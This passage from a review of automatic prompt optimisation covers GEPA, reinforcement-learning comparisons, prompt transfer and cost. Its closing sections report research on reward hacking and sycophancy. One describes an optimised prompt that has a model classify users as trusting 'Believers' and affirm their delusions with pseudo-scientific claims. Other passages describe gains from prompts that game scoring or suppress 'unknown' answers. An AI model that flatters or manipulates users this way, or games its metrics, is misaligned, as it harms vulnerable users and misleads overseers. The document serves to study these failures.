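The prompts also did not come to reproduce the false answers they were trained on. Over 100 rounds on the same 30 questions, ordinary training would eventually fit whatever answers it received, right or wrong, but here accuracy on the training questions stayed about where it had been after the first ten rounds. On GPQA, one sentence telling the target model to choose the option after the correct one would have matched every false answer. An optimiser that worked purely from the errors might have found that rule.

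Melcer and colleagues think the gains come mainly from instructions about the format and from general advice, such as to reason step by step, avoid concluding "unknown", or be brief enough to finish within the length limit. The optimiser model can write such advice whatever the correct answers are, and sometimes without seeing any examples. Accuracy rose on GPQA and arithmetic when it received only the prompt and a request to improve it, while merely rewording the prompt helped on neither. But the gradient-like method did better still on arithmetic, and on Web of Lies in the runs without validation, so the examples contributed something.

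### A wrong diagnosis that raised the score

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies shows how an incorrect critique can help. In the run that produced this prompt, the optimiser model did not see the correct answers. Another LLM, the critic, judged the target model's answers, and the program used the correct answers only to improve the critic's prompt.

In one round, the target model answered "unknown" to all the questions. For one puzzle, the critic wrote that Raymond, Murphy and Sima all tell the truth. This was wrong because, for one of the three, the puzzle doesn't give enough information to decide. The optimiser model concluded that such puzzles always have definite answers, and a later version of the prompt included the instruction "NEVER accept 'unknown' prematurely".

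Melcer and colleagues tested the finished prompt's eight sections separately, and the section ruling out the answer "unknown" clearly affected accuracy. Its claim about the puzzles is false, but "unknown" is rarely correct, and the target model was usually wrong when it gave that answer. The researchers call this "prevalence hacking" because the prompt gains accuracy by ruling out an uncommon answer. When the optimiser model could see the correct answers, it had to allow for the puzzles where "unknown" was right, so it wrote milder advice, such as to try several approaches first. This advice was more accurate but led to a lower score, because the target model often gave up early anyway.

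In the moderation prompt, the equivalent would be an instruction never to choose High Harm. If that label is rare and the target model uses it too often, the instruction would raise accuracy even though every serious threat would get the wrong label. This failure would show up in macro F1.

In a follow-up experiment on the same puzzles, using validation to choose among five new prompts per round gave significantly better results than no validation, but using it to test a single new prompt did not. The benefit seems to come mainly from having more chances to find an effective instruction, and less from rejecting bad edits.

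### Would the same hold for a long prompt?

A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real loss. With 30 runs per condition, the tests had a 79 per cent chance of detecting a large effect, which Melcer and colleagues define as 0.8 standard deviations. With only 5 runs, as in the validated experiments, the chance was 12 per cent, so those experiments provide almost no evidence that false answers are harmless. More runs would have been expensive, as the experiments had already cost about $42,500.

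False answers may also do more damage in the selection step than in the critiques. On arithmetic, when the training answers were already false, making the validation answers false too lowered accuracy further, though the drop was only just statistically significant. This is plausible because an optimiser model can use general knowledge to correct for false answers, unlike a program that ranks prompts by them.

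The starting prompts are a bigger reason for caution. A one-line prompt lacks an answer format and general advice, so the optimiser model can improve it a lot without understanding any of the errors. The moderation prompt already has both. Its remaining problems are mostly specific questions, such as whether the exception for reported abuse outranks the rule about slurs, and the optimiser model can answer them only by using the correct labels. If someone changed the label of every quoted slur from No Harm to Moderate Harm, an optimiser model that relied on the labels would probably delete the exception.

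ACE provides some evidence for this, because its gain on labelling financial terms nearly disappeared without correct answers. That test removed the answers, whereas Melcer and colleagues used false ones, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. A direct test would give an optimiser a long expert-written prompt and false labels.

### Failures, successes or no examples

An experiment from September 2026 kept the correct answers unchanged and varied which examples the optimiser model received. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was both the target and the optimiser model. The search followed GEPA's pattern for 20 rounds. The researchers compared nine versions on five benchmarks. They ran each version once per benchmark and evaluated each final prompt three times on the test set.

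The gains over the starting prompt, in percentage points, were:

| What the optimiser model received | LiveBench maths | Olympiad maths | GPQA | HotpotQA | Precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only failures | 33.7 | 7.6 | −3.1 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Equal numbers of failures and successes | 28.2 | 6.2 | −2.7 | −0.7 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| Failures and successes as they occurred | 13.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
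| No examples | 6.8 | 5.1 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| No examples, but extra testing of candidates | 12.2 | 5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Examples in every other round | 12.6 | 3.6 | −2.7 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The other three versions averaged between 2.2 and 4.6. In one, an LLM read the candidates and chose among them. In the other two, the optimiser model had instructions either to include facts about the subject or to leave them out.

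On average, using failures alone did best and using no examples did worst, but this is weak evidence that examples matter. Most of the 8.0-point average gain for failures only comes from LiveBench, where accuracy rose from 34.0 to 67.7 per cent. Without it, the average gain is 1.5 points for failures only, 0.0 for no examples and 3.3 for examples in every other round. Little can be concluded from differences of about a point, since three versions that kept the HotpotQA starting prompt unchanged show apparent losses of 0.7 to 0.9 points.

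On GPQA, every version that replaced the starting prompt lowered accuracy. The questions depend on scientific knowledge, and a few errors about particular reactions or particles reveal little that would help with other questions.

### Where the mathematics gain came from

A gain of 33.7 points from one prompt is so large that it needs an explanation other than better mathematics. One possible explanation is the length limit. If the target model reaches it before stating its answer, the program marks the answer wrong, however good the reasoning was. The prompt based on failures does warn the target model not to continue "until the token limit is reached".

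But three other LiveBench prompts contain similar warnings, and they gained only 8.5 to 12.9 points. The prompt based on equal numbers of failures and successes gained 28.2 points, though it only asks for a concise derivation and doesn't mention the limit. Cut-off answers therefore probably explain some of the gain but not most of it. However, a prompt's wording is only indirect evidence. Counting the cut-off answers under each prompt would be a better test.

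The scoring program may have caused some of the errors. Some LiveBench questions require the model to write the letter of its chosen option five times. One of the prompts quotes feedback saying that the answer was "EEEEE" and the correct one "E", so the program apparently accepted only a single letter. A model that solved the problem and followed the instructions would then be marked wrong.

The two prompts with the largest gains both deal with this conflict. The one based on failures tells the target model to ignore the request for repeated letters in its final boxed answer, and the one based on examples tells it to put the single letter in the box. Four of the other prompts based on examples tell it to repeat the letter if the question says so, and they gained between 8.5 and 13.3 points. Much of the improvement on LiveBench therefore probably comes from fitting the answers to the scoring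 program.

Here the optimiser model did find a real cause of the errors, but it was in the scoring. The model could hardly have found this without examples, because the task description contains nothing about repeated letters.

This also helps to reconcile the experiment with Melcer and colleagues' results. If the feedback had wrongly given "B" as the correct answer, it would still have shown the optimiser model that the program required one letter, not five. Examples can therefore be essential even when it makes no difference whether their labels are correct, because they show the form of the questions and expected answers, and how the target model tends to respond.

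The HotpotQA prompts follow a similar pattern to the "unknown" prompt. Only three of the nine versions found a prompt that beat the starting one during the search. All three prompts told the target model to use its own knowledge when the supplied passages lacked a fact, and not to refuse. One also included the correct spelling of a film director's name from a training question. These prompts gained between 2.7 and 7.8 points on the benchmark. But they would be worse for someone who wants answers based on the supplied documents, because the model would no longer refuse when a fact is missing.

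### Can successes show what to preserve?

Giving the optimiser model only successes works badly. In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had TextGrad revise a prompt once, starting from 74.1 per cent accuracy. A revision based on a failed example raised accuracy to 88.9 per cent, while one based on a correctly answered example lowered it to 38.5 per cent. Batches of failures also beat batches of successes on object counting, navigation puzzles and school mathematics. This makes sense because an optimiser model that has to improve a correct answer will suggest changes even if none are needed.

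Working only from failures caused a different problem. After 12 rounds, the prompt had grown to over 1,000 tokens and its accuracy had fallen back to 73.2 per cent. According to Xu and colleagues, rules written for hard cases had made easy cases needlessly complicated. They kept the critiques of failures but tested each candidate on 20 examples that the model had answered correctly with the original prompt. They accepted a candidate only if its gain on the hard cases clearly exceeded its loss on these examples. In their illustration, this led to a prompt of about 300 tokens with an accuracy of 95.1 per cent.

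Critiques can also draw on successes. In *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave the optimiser the target model's failures together with similar examples that the model had got right. In content moderation, the model might misjudge the neighbour's complaint but correctly judge a journalist's article that quotes the same slur. A useful critique would then explain why the prompt works for the article but not for the complaint.

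The program finds such groups with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the examples by a simple yes-or-no property. It chooses the split that best separates right answers from wrong ones, which it measures by the information gain:

$$\text{gain} = h - (q_1 h_1 + q_2 h_2)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy of the whole set of examples, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the entropies of the two parts, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of the examples in each part. Entropy is 1 if half of the answers are wrong and 0 if all are right or all are wrong.

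Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong, so $h = 1$. Of the 40 longest answers, 36 are wrong, compared with 14 of the other 60. The entropies of the two groups are 0.47 and 0.78, so the gain is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.47 - 0.6 \times 0.78 = 0.34$. A property unrelated to the errors would have a gain near zero. The program would pass along the rule that defines the group of long answers, together with the group itself, including some of its four correct answers.

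Koh and colleagues tested a single edit on HotpotQA, with GPT-4.1-mini as both models. The test set had 500 questions, and the starting prompt got 51.4 per cent of them right:

| Examples in the critique | Accuracy | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures and successes from one group | 60.4 | 54 | 9 |
| Failures from one group | 54.6 | 35 | 19 |
| Failures and successes chosen at random | 59.0 | 52 | 14 |

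Adding the successes raised accuracy by 5.8 points and halved the number of broken answers. Finding a coherent group mattered much less, since randomly chosen failures and successes did nearly as well. In the September experiment, adding successes did not help, and equal numbers of failures and successes averaged half a point less than failures alone. It is hard to say which result is more typical, because Koh and colleagues ran the search only once, and each row depends on one edit that the optimiser model happened to write.

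The successful edit was also simple. Most of the failures in the group were answers of the wrong length, such as a whole sentence where the benchmark expected a name. The correct answers nearby were short, and the edit told the target model to return only the exact short answer. Wrong length is a real cause of errors, but it again concerns the form of the answer. In the next round, the optimiser model's edit for a different fault repaired 7 validation answers and broke 36, so the program rejected it.

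Koh and colleagues at LinkedIn developed the method for prompts that grade search results on several criteria. This task is closer to content moderation than HotpotQA is, because the critique can identify which criterion the target model misapplied. They mention an internal gain of about 12 points but have not published the supporting data.

### Which diagnoses and edits go with better scores

RPT diagnoses every error in each round, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues recorded how the score changed in the round after each type of diagnosis. On HotPotQA, some of the largest gains followed diagnoses that the target model had misunderstood the question, extracted the wrong words from a passage, or answered too broadly or too narrowly. In mathematics, gains also tended to follow diagnoses of arithmetic mistakes, confused notation and faulty logic, though persistent faults often took several revisions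 to fix.

These diagnoses are more specific than "reason step by step", and if they were correct, we would expect gains. But gains could also come from regression to the mean, because a type of failure is most noticeable in a round with an unusually bad score, and the next score will tend to be better whatever the edit.

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* examines the edits rather than the diagnoses. Its main data are 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPRO searches on 11 benchmarks. For each kind of edit, the researchers compared the change in accuracy in pairs with that edit and pairs without it. Optimisers may make some edits mainly when a prompt is already doing badly, so the researchers weighted the pairs to make the earlier prompts in the two groups more alike.

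Four of the 75 associations they tested were strong enough to survive a correction for the number of tests:

| Change to the prompt | Tasks | Difference in accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" | School mathematics | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |
| More redundant or irrelevant material | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 |
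| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 |

General advice, which Melcer and colleagues consider the main source of gains, can therefore also be associated with losses. The mathematics result comes mostly from one benchmark, MultiArith, where the unweighted difference was 27.7 points. On the other, GSM8K, it was 1.9 points, based on only 14 edits. Accuracy on the mathematics tasks also started at about 97 per cent, so edits had little room to improve it. On questions that require several facts, general instructions were also associated with gains that were 4.4 points smaller, but this association was not significant after the correction. Neither was the broader pattern that more complex prompts do worse in mathematics and on such questions.

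All of these results are observational. The weighting can only account for differences that the researchers measured, and an optimiser often makes several changes in one edit. General instructions may be harmful, or optimisers may add them when a search is already going badly.

In the same paper's observational data, edits that added step-by-step reasoning tended to go with lower mathematics scores. But in a small experiment, when the researchers added a structured step-by-step instruction to a small model's prompt, the model solved 15 of 25 school mathematics problems instead of 7.

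## How does prompt editing compare with training the model?

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make it more likely to produce the answers in a set of examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score answers. The model attempts each task, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the input through any tool calls to the scored answer. Testing a prompt on one example is also a rollout, so researchers often compare prompt editing with RL by the number of rollouts each needs.

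GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common RL method, has the model attempt the same problem several times and gives each attempt $i$ an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If 3 of 12 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure −0.6, so training makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 12 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, but an optimiser model could still use an error message to improve the prompt.

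### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA, which revises prompts in response to written feedback, with GRPO on six tasks. The target model was Qwen3 8B, and GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (claims that need several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
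| PUPA (keeping private details from another model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beats GRPO by 6 per cent on average and by up to 20 per cent, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The leads are in percentage points, and the abstract of the conference version gives the largest as 19. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its best prompt, out of 3,593 in the full run. Over whole runs, GEPA used about six times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

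HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than nine tenths of GEPA's total lead over GRPO. On the other four tasks, GEPA is ahead by less than a point on average. In HotpotQA and HoVer, the model has to search for documents. GEPA's optimiser model received a list of the documents still missing, while GRPO received only a score. GEPA's ability to use such feedback is a real advantage, but the experiment therefore compares two kinds of feedback as well as prompt editing and weight training.

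GRPO might also have done better with a different setup. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they instead trained all the weights on a version of HoVer, GEPA's lead was similar. But 24,000 rollouts is modest for RL, and they note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands. They had no GRPO results for a larger model. The starting prompts were also very short, which left GEPA more to add than an expert-written prompt would.

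### Longer training reverses the result

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, repeated the comparison with a different RL method and much more training. Agrawal was one of the three joint first authors. The model was again Qwen3 8B, and the tasks were CodeIO, which involves predicting a program's output, and a hard version of HoVer:

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
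|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA alone | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| RL alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| RL and GEPA in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

The CodeIO result for RL comes after 1,100 steps of 256 rollouts each. That is about 280,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times GRPO's budget in the earlier experiment. GEPA may therefore learn faster than RL at first and then fall behind, although the two experiments also used different tasks and training methods.

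Other studies suggest that the choice of prompt optimiser matters too. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) repeatedly revise a single prompt instead of maintaining a pool of prompts, and match or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts. GRPO still had an advantage on some of their tasks, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 23.8 to 13.5 per cent when GEPA started from a defective prompt for school mathematics. Another optimiser reached 87.6 per cent from the same prompt, so GEPA's failure there is not evidence of a limit to prompting itself. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) suggests that GEPA may explore less well than RL because it makes a few large changes instead of many small ones.

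### What a prompt can't change

Prompt editing leaves the target model's weights fixed, which limits what even a better search can achieve. A prompt can supply a fact, such as the meaning of a new coded slur, or a procedure to follow. But if the model can't carry out the procedure reliably, more instructions may not help.

In these experiments, training the model had its clearest advantage over prompt editing in mathematics. GRPO beat GEPA by six points on AIME. When Tiwari and colleagues combined training with prompt editing on another set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent, and almost all of the gain came from training the weights. However, their mathematics model was unusually bad at following instructions, which limits what any prompt can do.

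A model with fixed weights can often do more than it does under an ordinary prompt. *P2O* (2026) uses carefully evolved prompts to help a model solve problems it otherwise fails, then trains the weights so that the model can solve them without the prompts.

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, proved a bound on how far prompting can fall behind training. In their setup, a small language model called the prompter rewrites each user's message $x$ as $x'$, and a frozen model $\pi_F$ answers $x'$. They compare the average reward $J$ of these answers with that of $\pi^*$, the same model after ideal RL with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. If $\rho_0$ is the original prompter and $\rho^*$ the best one after training, then

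$$J(\pi^*) - J(\rho^*) \le r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(\pi^*, \pi_F)\big] + r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(\pi_F(x), \pi_F(x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_0)\big]$$

- $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $d$ measures how different two distributions of answers are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).
- The first term is large if RL would change the frozen model's answers a lot. No prompter can reduce it.
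- The second term measures how much the original prompter's rewriting already changes the answers.
- The KL divergence in the third term measures how far training has moved the prompter from $\rho_0$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on that movement.

The third term lowers the bound because the best prompter moves away from $\rho_0$ only if the extra reward is at least as large as the penalty. If $r_{\max}$ is 1 and the three terms are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.15, prompting can trail by at most 0.25.

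The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible prompter and that both methods pursue the same reward. It gives only an upper limit on the gap, so it doesn't prove that RL is better. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that moving the prompter a limited distance could be enough to match RL. But if the frozen model does equally badly however the prompter rewrites a message, the best prompter is the original one, so the third term is zero and the gap can be large.

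GPT-4 compared the frozen models' answers with and without the prompter on 100 messages from each of three datasets. It preferred the answers with the prompter in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and rated the other a tie. The average reward came close to that of a model trained by RL.

Align-Pro rewrites each user's message rather than editing one fixed system prompt. Putting the same moderation prompt before every comment is a very restricted form of rewriting, so the bound doesn't directly apply. *p1* (2026) is closer to the moderation case because it uses RL to train a model that writes a single system prompt. On reasoning benchmarks where GEPA barely improved on the base model, *p1* made clear gains by training on a small selection of problems.

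### What a long prompt costs to run

For a worked example of what a long prompt adds to every call, take GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens in the experiments by Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. If the 1,000-word moderation prompt comes to 1,300 tokens, the prompt alone costs the following for a million comments:

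| Prompt | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word question | 10 | $2 | – |
| Moderation prompt | 1,300 | $260 | $44 |
| Moderation prompt after doubling in length | 2,600 | $520 | $88 |

The last column applies the 83 per cent saving that Zhang and colleagues reported for caching. Comments of 100 tokens each would add $20, and labels of 5 tokens each would add $6.

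A longer prompt makes each call more expensive, so whether it is worth using depends on the gain. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened a prompt for checking an agent's tool calls from 358 to 1,599 tokens and raised two accuracy scores by 1.5 and 2.8 points. At Luna's price, the added text would cost about $250 per million calls, before any discount for caching.

Reasoning can cost much more than the prompt. On chess positions, Luna generated about 1,500 tokens per answer, which costs more than $1,800 per million calls. A prompt that shortens the reasoning or the answer can therefore save more than it costs. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a prompt from GEPA reduced a DeepSeek reasoning model's average output on mathematics problems from 1,104 to 727 tokens, and the average response time fell from 66 to 46 seconds.

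Training the moderation policy into the weights could remove most of the prompt's cost, but it means paying for the training and running the resulting model. Optimising a prompt is cheap by comparison. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 running GEPA on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini.

### Does a prompt keep its gains on another model?

The evidence is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 Mini with the unchanged prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B. Its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Half of the 9.0-point gain came from HotpotQA.

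Marchenko and Somov got the opposite result. Four prompts optimised for Gemma 3 12B had significantly raised its accuracy on the group of examples where the starting prompt did worst, but none of the gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. A prompt from APE did significantly worse than the starting prompt on both models, and one from GEPA did so on GPT-4o-mini. Lucky selection could explain the lost gains but not the significant losses, so these prompts had probably adapted to Gemma.

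Lesort and colleagues tested 49 transfers of prompts between models on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models. A prompt from a much weaker model, Jev 1.13, improved all seven, and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy more than any prompt optimised for DeepSeek had on average.

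Smaller studies are also divided. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), transferred prompts lowered accuracy on a logical inference test by an average of 1.4 points. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts optimised for Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B. But in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts from three older vision-language models, including an earlier Qwen model, scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher on Qwen3.5-4B than a prompt that TextGrad had optimised for that model.

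The closest evidence on updates to the same model comes from Tiwari and colleagues. On HoVer-hard, the retrained model scored 11.6 per cent with the original prompt, 17.9 with a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the old weights, and 21.2 with one optimised for the new weights. The transferred prompt therefore kept about two thirds of the improvement. A moderation team that changes models should at least rerun its test comments, because it can't predict from the average result of other people's transfers whether its own prompt will do better or worse.

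### Do stronger models gain less?

Lesort and colleagues ran six optimisers on eight target models, all starting from a one-sentence prompt. The table gives the percentage of chess puzzles solved, averaged over three runs, with the best optimiser for each model:

| Target model | Output tokens per answer | Starting prompt | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | – | 7.3 | 9.3* |
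| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5 | 10.4* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5 | 16.3* |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3 | 33.9* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7 | 31.7 (no improvement) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9 | 32.7 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain. Choosing the best of six optimisers makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

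Among the target models, the weakest gained almost nothing from optimised prompts, the third strongest gained the most, and the two strongest had no significant gain. The two strongest were also the only targets that reasoned at length before answering. Such models may already do much of what an optimised prompt would tell them to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest model in the study, wrote the prompts and was not a target.

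Other comparisons give mixed results on whether stronger models gain more. GEPA's average gain was 12.2 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 9.6 with the weaker Qwen3 8B, but ACE gained much less on AppWorld with GPT-5.1 than with DeepSeek-V3.1. *PRIME* (2026) found that smaller models gained more, though it tested structured prompts without a critique-based optimiser.

How much a model can still improve on a task may matter more than its general strength. *GFlowPO* (2026) chose six reasoning tasks on which GPT-4.1 was far from perfect, and GEPA raised the model's average from 71.2 to 76.8. Even a model with a high score can lose points over the form of its answers. The DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy rose from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent, largely because GEPA's prompt specified how to write the final answer, for instance as an exact value and not a decimal.

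### Doing both

In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts with MIPRO and then trained the weights with GRPO. On average across three tasks and two models with 8 billion weights, the combination did 5 per cent better than MIPRO alone and 3 per cent better than GRPO alone.

Tiwari and colleagues alternate between the two:

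1. GEPA finds several prompts that suit the current weights, each good at different examples.
2. RL trains the weights for six steps, dividing the attempts at each problem among these prompts.
3. GEPA updates the prompts for the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

Combining GEPA with RL scored 2 to 3 points higher than RL alone on CodeIO and HoVer-hard. It also reached RL's best score with about half as many rollouts, counting those GEPA used. On CodeIO, small edits to the current best prompt worked better than letting the optimiser model rewrite it from scratch. With one prompt per cycle, small edits added 1.5 points to RL's score, while full rewrites added 0.2 despite having twice the evaluation budget.

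Optimising the prompt once and then training the weights brought no clear benefit over RL alone, unlike in the experiments by Ziems and colleagues. Tiwari and colleagues think that long training eventually builds into the weights what the prompt had supplied. If so, optimising the prompt first would help mainly when training is short.

The combined method also changed the model's behaviour less for the same score, which made later training easier. After RL alone on mathematics, further training on HoVer-hard left accuracy near zero. A model trained on mathematics with the combined method learned HoVer-hard about as well as one with no mathematics training.

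The researchers also tried moving a prompt's effect into the weights by training the model to give the same answers without the prompt as it would with it. This worked better than using the prompt alone but worse than the full combined method. A moderation team that did this would save the cost of sending a long prompt but lose a policy its members can read and correct.

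## Can an optimised prompt be relied on to control behaviour?

Most experiments on prompt optimisation measure whether a model gives the right answer, and many of them use text classification tasks. A high score for a moderation prompt shows that the target model can recognise abuse, but not that it would refuse to write abuse or stay honest with a user who wants agreement.

The difference is easy to miss because researchers sometimes describe classification in terms of behaviour. *MAC* (2026) presents a method for learning a "constitution", a list of written rules for a model, by adding, editing and removing one rule at a time, but tests it on tagging personal information in text. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) describes a search for the best list of good and bad strategies for steering a target model. The search scores each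 list by how well another LLM can use it to predict a judge's ratings of the target model. A high score therefore means that the list accurately describes the model's behaviour, which is useful but doesn't show that the list can control it.

### Prompts optimised for conduct

*Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to optimise a prompt for good conduct in general. Its method, DRPO, first improves the answers in a set of worked examples and then the system prompt, starting from a sentence such as "You are a helpful assistant." For each test question, an LLM judge chooses the relevant criteria and can add new ones. For a question about today's news, for instance, the model should admit the limits of its knowledge. The judge's average score and comments guide a beam search.

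GPT-4 Turbo then rated answers to 800 questions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a tuned model has had further training to act as an assistant:

| Model | Base, basic prompt | Base, DRPO | Tuned, basic prompt | Tuned, DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
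| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

Singla and colleagues conclude that base models with DRPO outperform tuned ones. In this table, this holds for two of the three models, and only when the tuned model has the basic prompt. The comparison with an earlier hand-written prompt is also doubtful for Llama 3 8B, because its six scores exactly match those of the tuned Mistral model, which looks like a copying error.

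The averages are weak evidence of how safely a model behaves, since they leave out 200 further questions on harmful requests. With gpt-3.5-turbo, DRPO's prompts mostly changed the style of the answers, raising depth by 0.77 and engagement by 1.03 but helpfulness by only 0.11 and factuality by 0.12.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a more demanding test. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied it in advice about personal conflicts. Their method has the model simulate how the other people involved would react to several possible replies, then trains its weights to favour replies that none of them would veto. When users said they meant to cause harm, the share of replies endorsing the plan, among those that took a clear position, fell from 34.4 per cent before training to 3.4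 per cent after. The prompt optimiser GEPA never found an instruction that did better than the original.

It doesn't follow that prompts can't reduce sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested hand-written system prompts on newer models, in conversations of several turns. One of the prompts told the model to hold its position under pressure and draw proportionate conclusions, while still responding warmly to what the user disclosed. The rates of sycophancy were:

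| Model | Baseline prompt | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

A stricter prompt, which required a neutral and factual tone, reduced sycophancy by another 5 to 18 points. But with that prompt, 8 to 42 per cent of replies failed to acknowledge the user's feelings properly, compared with at most 2 in 110 for the warmer prompt. An optimiser that scored only sycophancy would have chosen the stricter prompt for every model. Even with the better prompts, a good deal of sycophancy remains. *BrokenMath* (2025) also found this when it had models check a mathematical problem for errors before trying to solve it.

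### Three settings with flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, deliberately gave an optimiser a bad metric to see what it would write. They built three settings in which a model can raise its reward by doing something its designers don't want:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it's B. The reward goes to the hinted answer if there is a hint and to the correct answer otherwise.
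- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about delusional ideas, for example that a parked car is following them. Notes on earlier conversations show whether each user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. The model earns reward for agreeing with trusting users and for giving sceptical users a sensible answer.
- **Word chains.** The model links two words through common phrases and then has to list reasons why each link might be invalid. An LLM grader reads the whole reply, so honest self-criticism can lower the score.

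In each setting, a second score, the "true reward", measures what the designers want. GEPA optimised prompts to increase the flawed reward, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the target model and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 as the optimiser model. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same target model by RL on the same rewards.

All three hacks are simple enough for a model to carry out without reasoning step by step, so its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, need not mention them. Reading the chain of thought is the usual way to catch a trained model's reward hacking, so these settings favour prompts in the comparison, as Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge. They expect the chain of thought to be about as revealing as a prompt for complicated hacks, such as cheating on a programming test.

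### Do the prompts state what they teach?

The highest-scoring prompt for targeted sycophancy is about 3,500 characters long and explicitly tells the target model to use notes on the user to sort them into one of two groups. A "Believer" follows AI plans without checking them, while a "Skeptic" consults doctors, managers or other experts. The model must tell believers that their intuition is correct, cite quantum physics or systems theory in support, and never offer a psychological explanation. It must tell sceptics that no credible evidence exists and suggest that they see a professional. With this prompt, the model agreed with 92 per cent of the trusting users. The prompt scored 0.83 on the flawed reward and 0.46 on the true reward.

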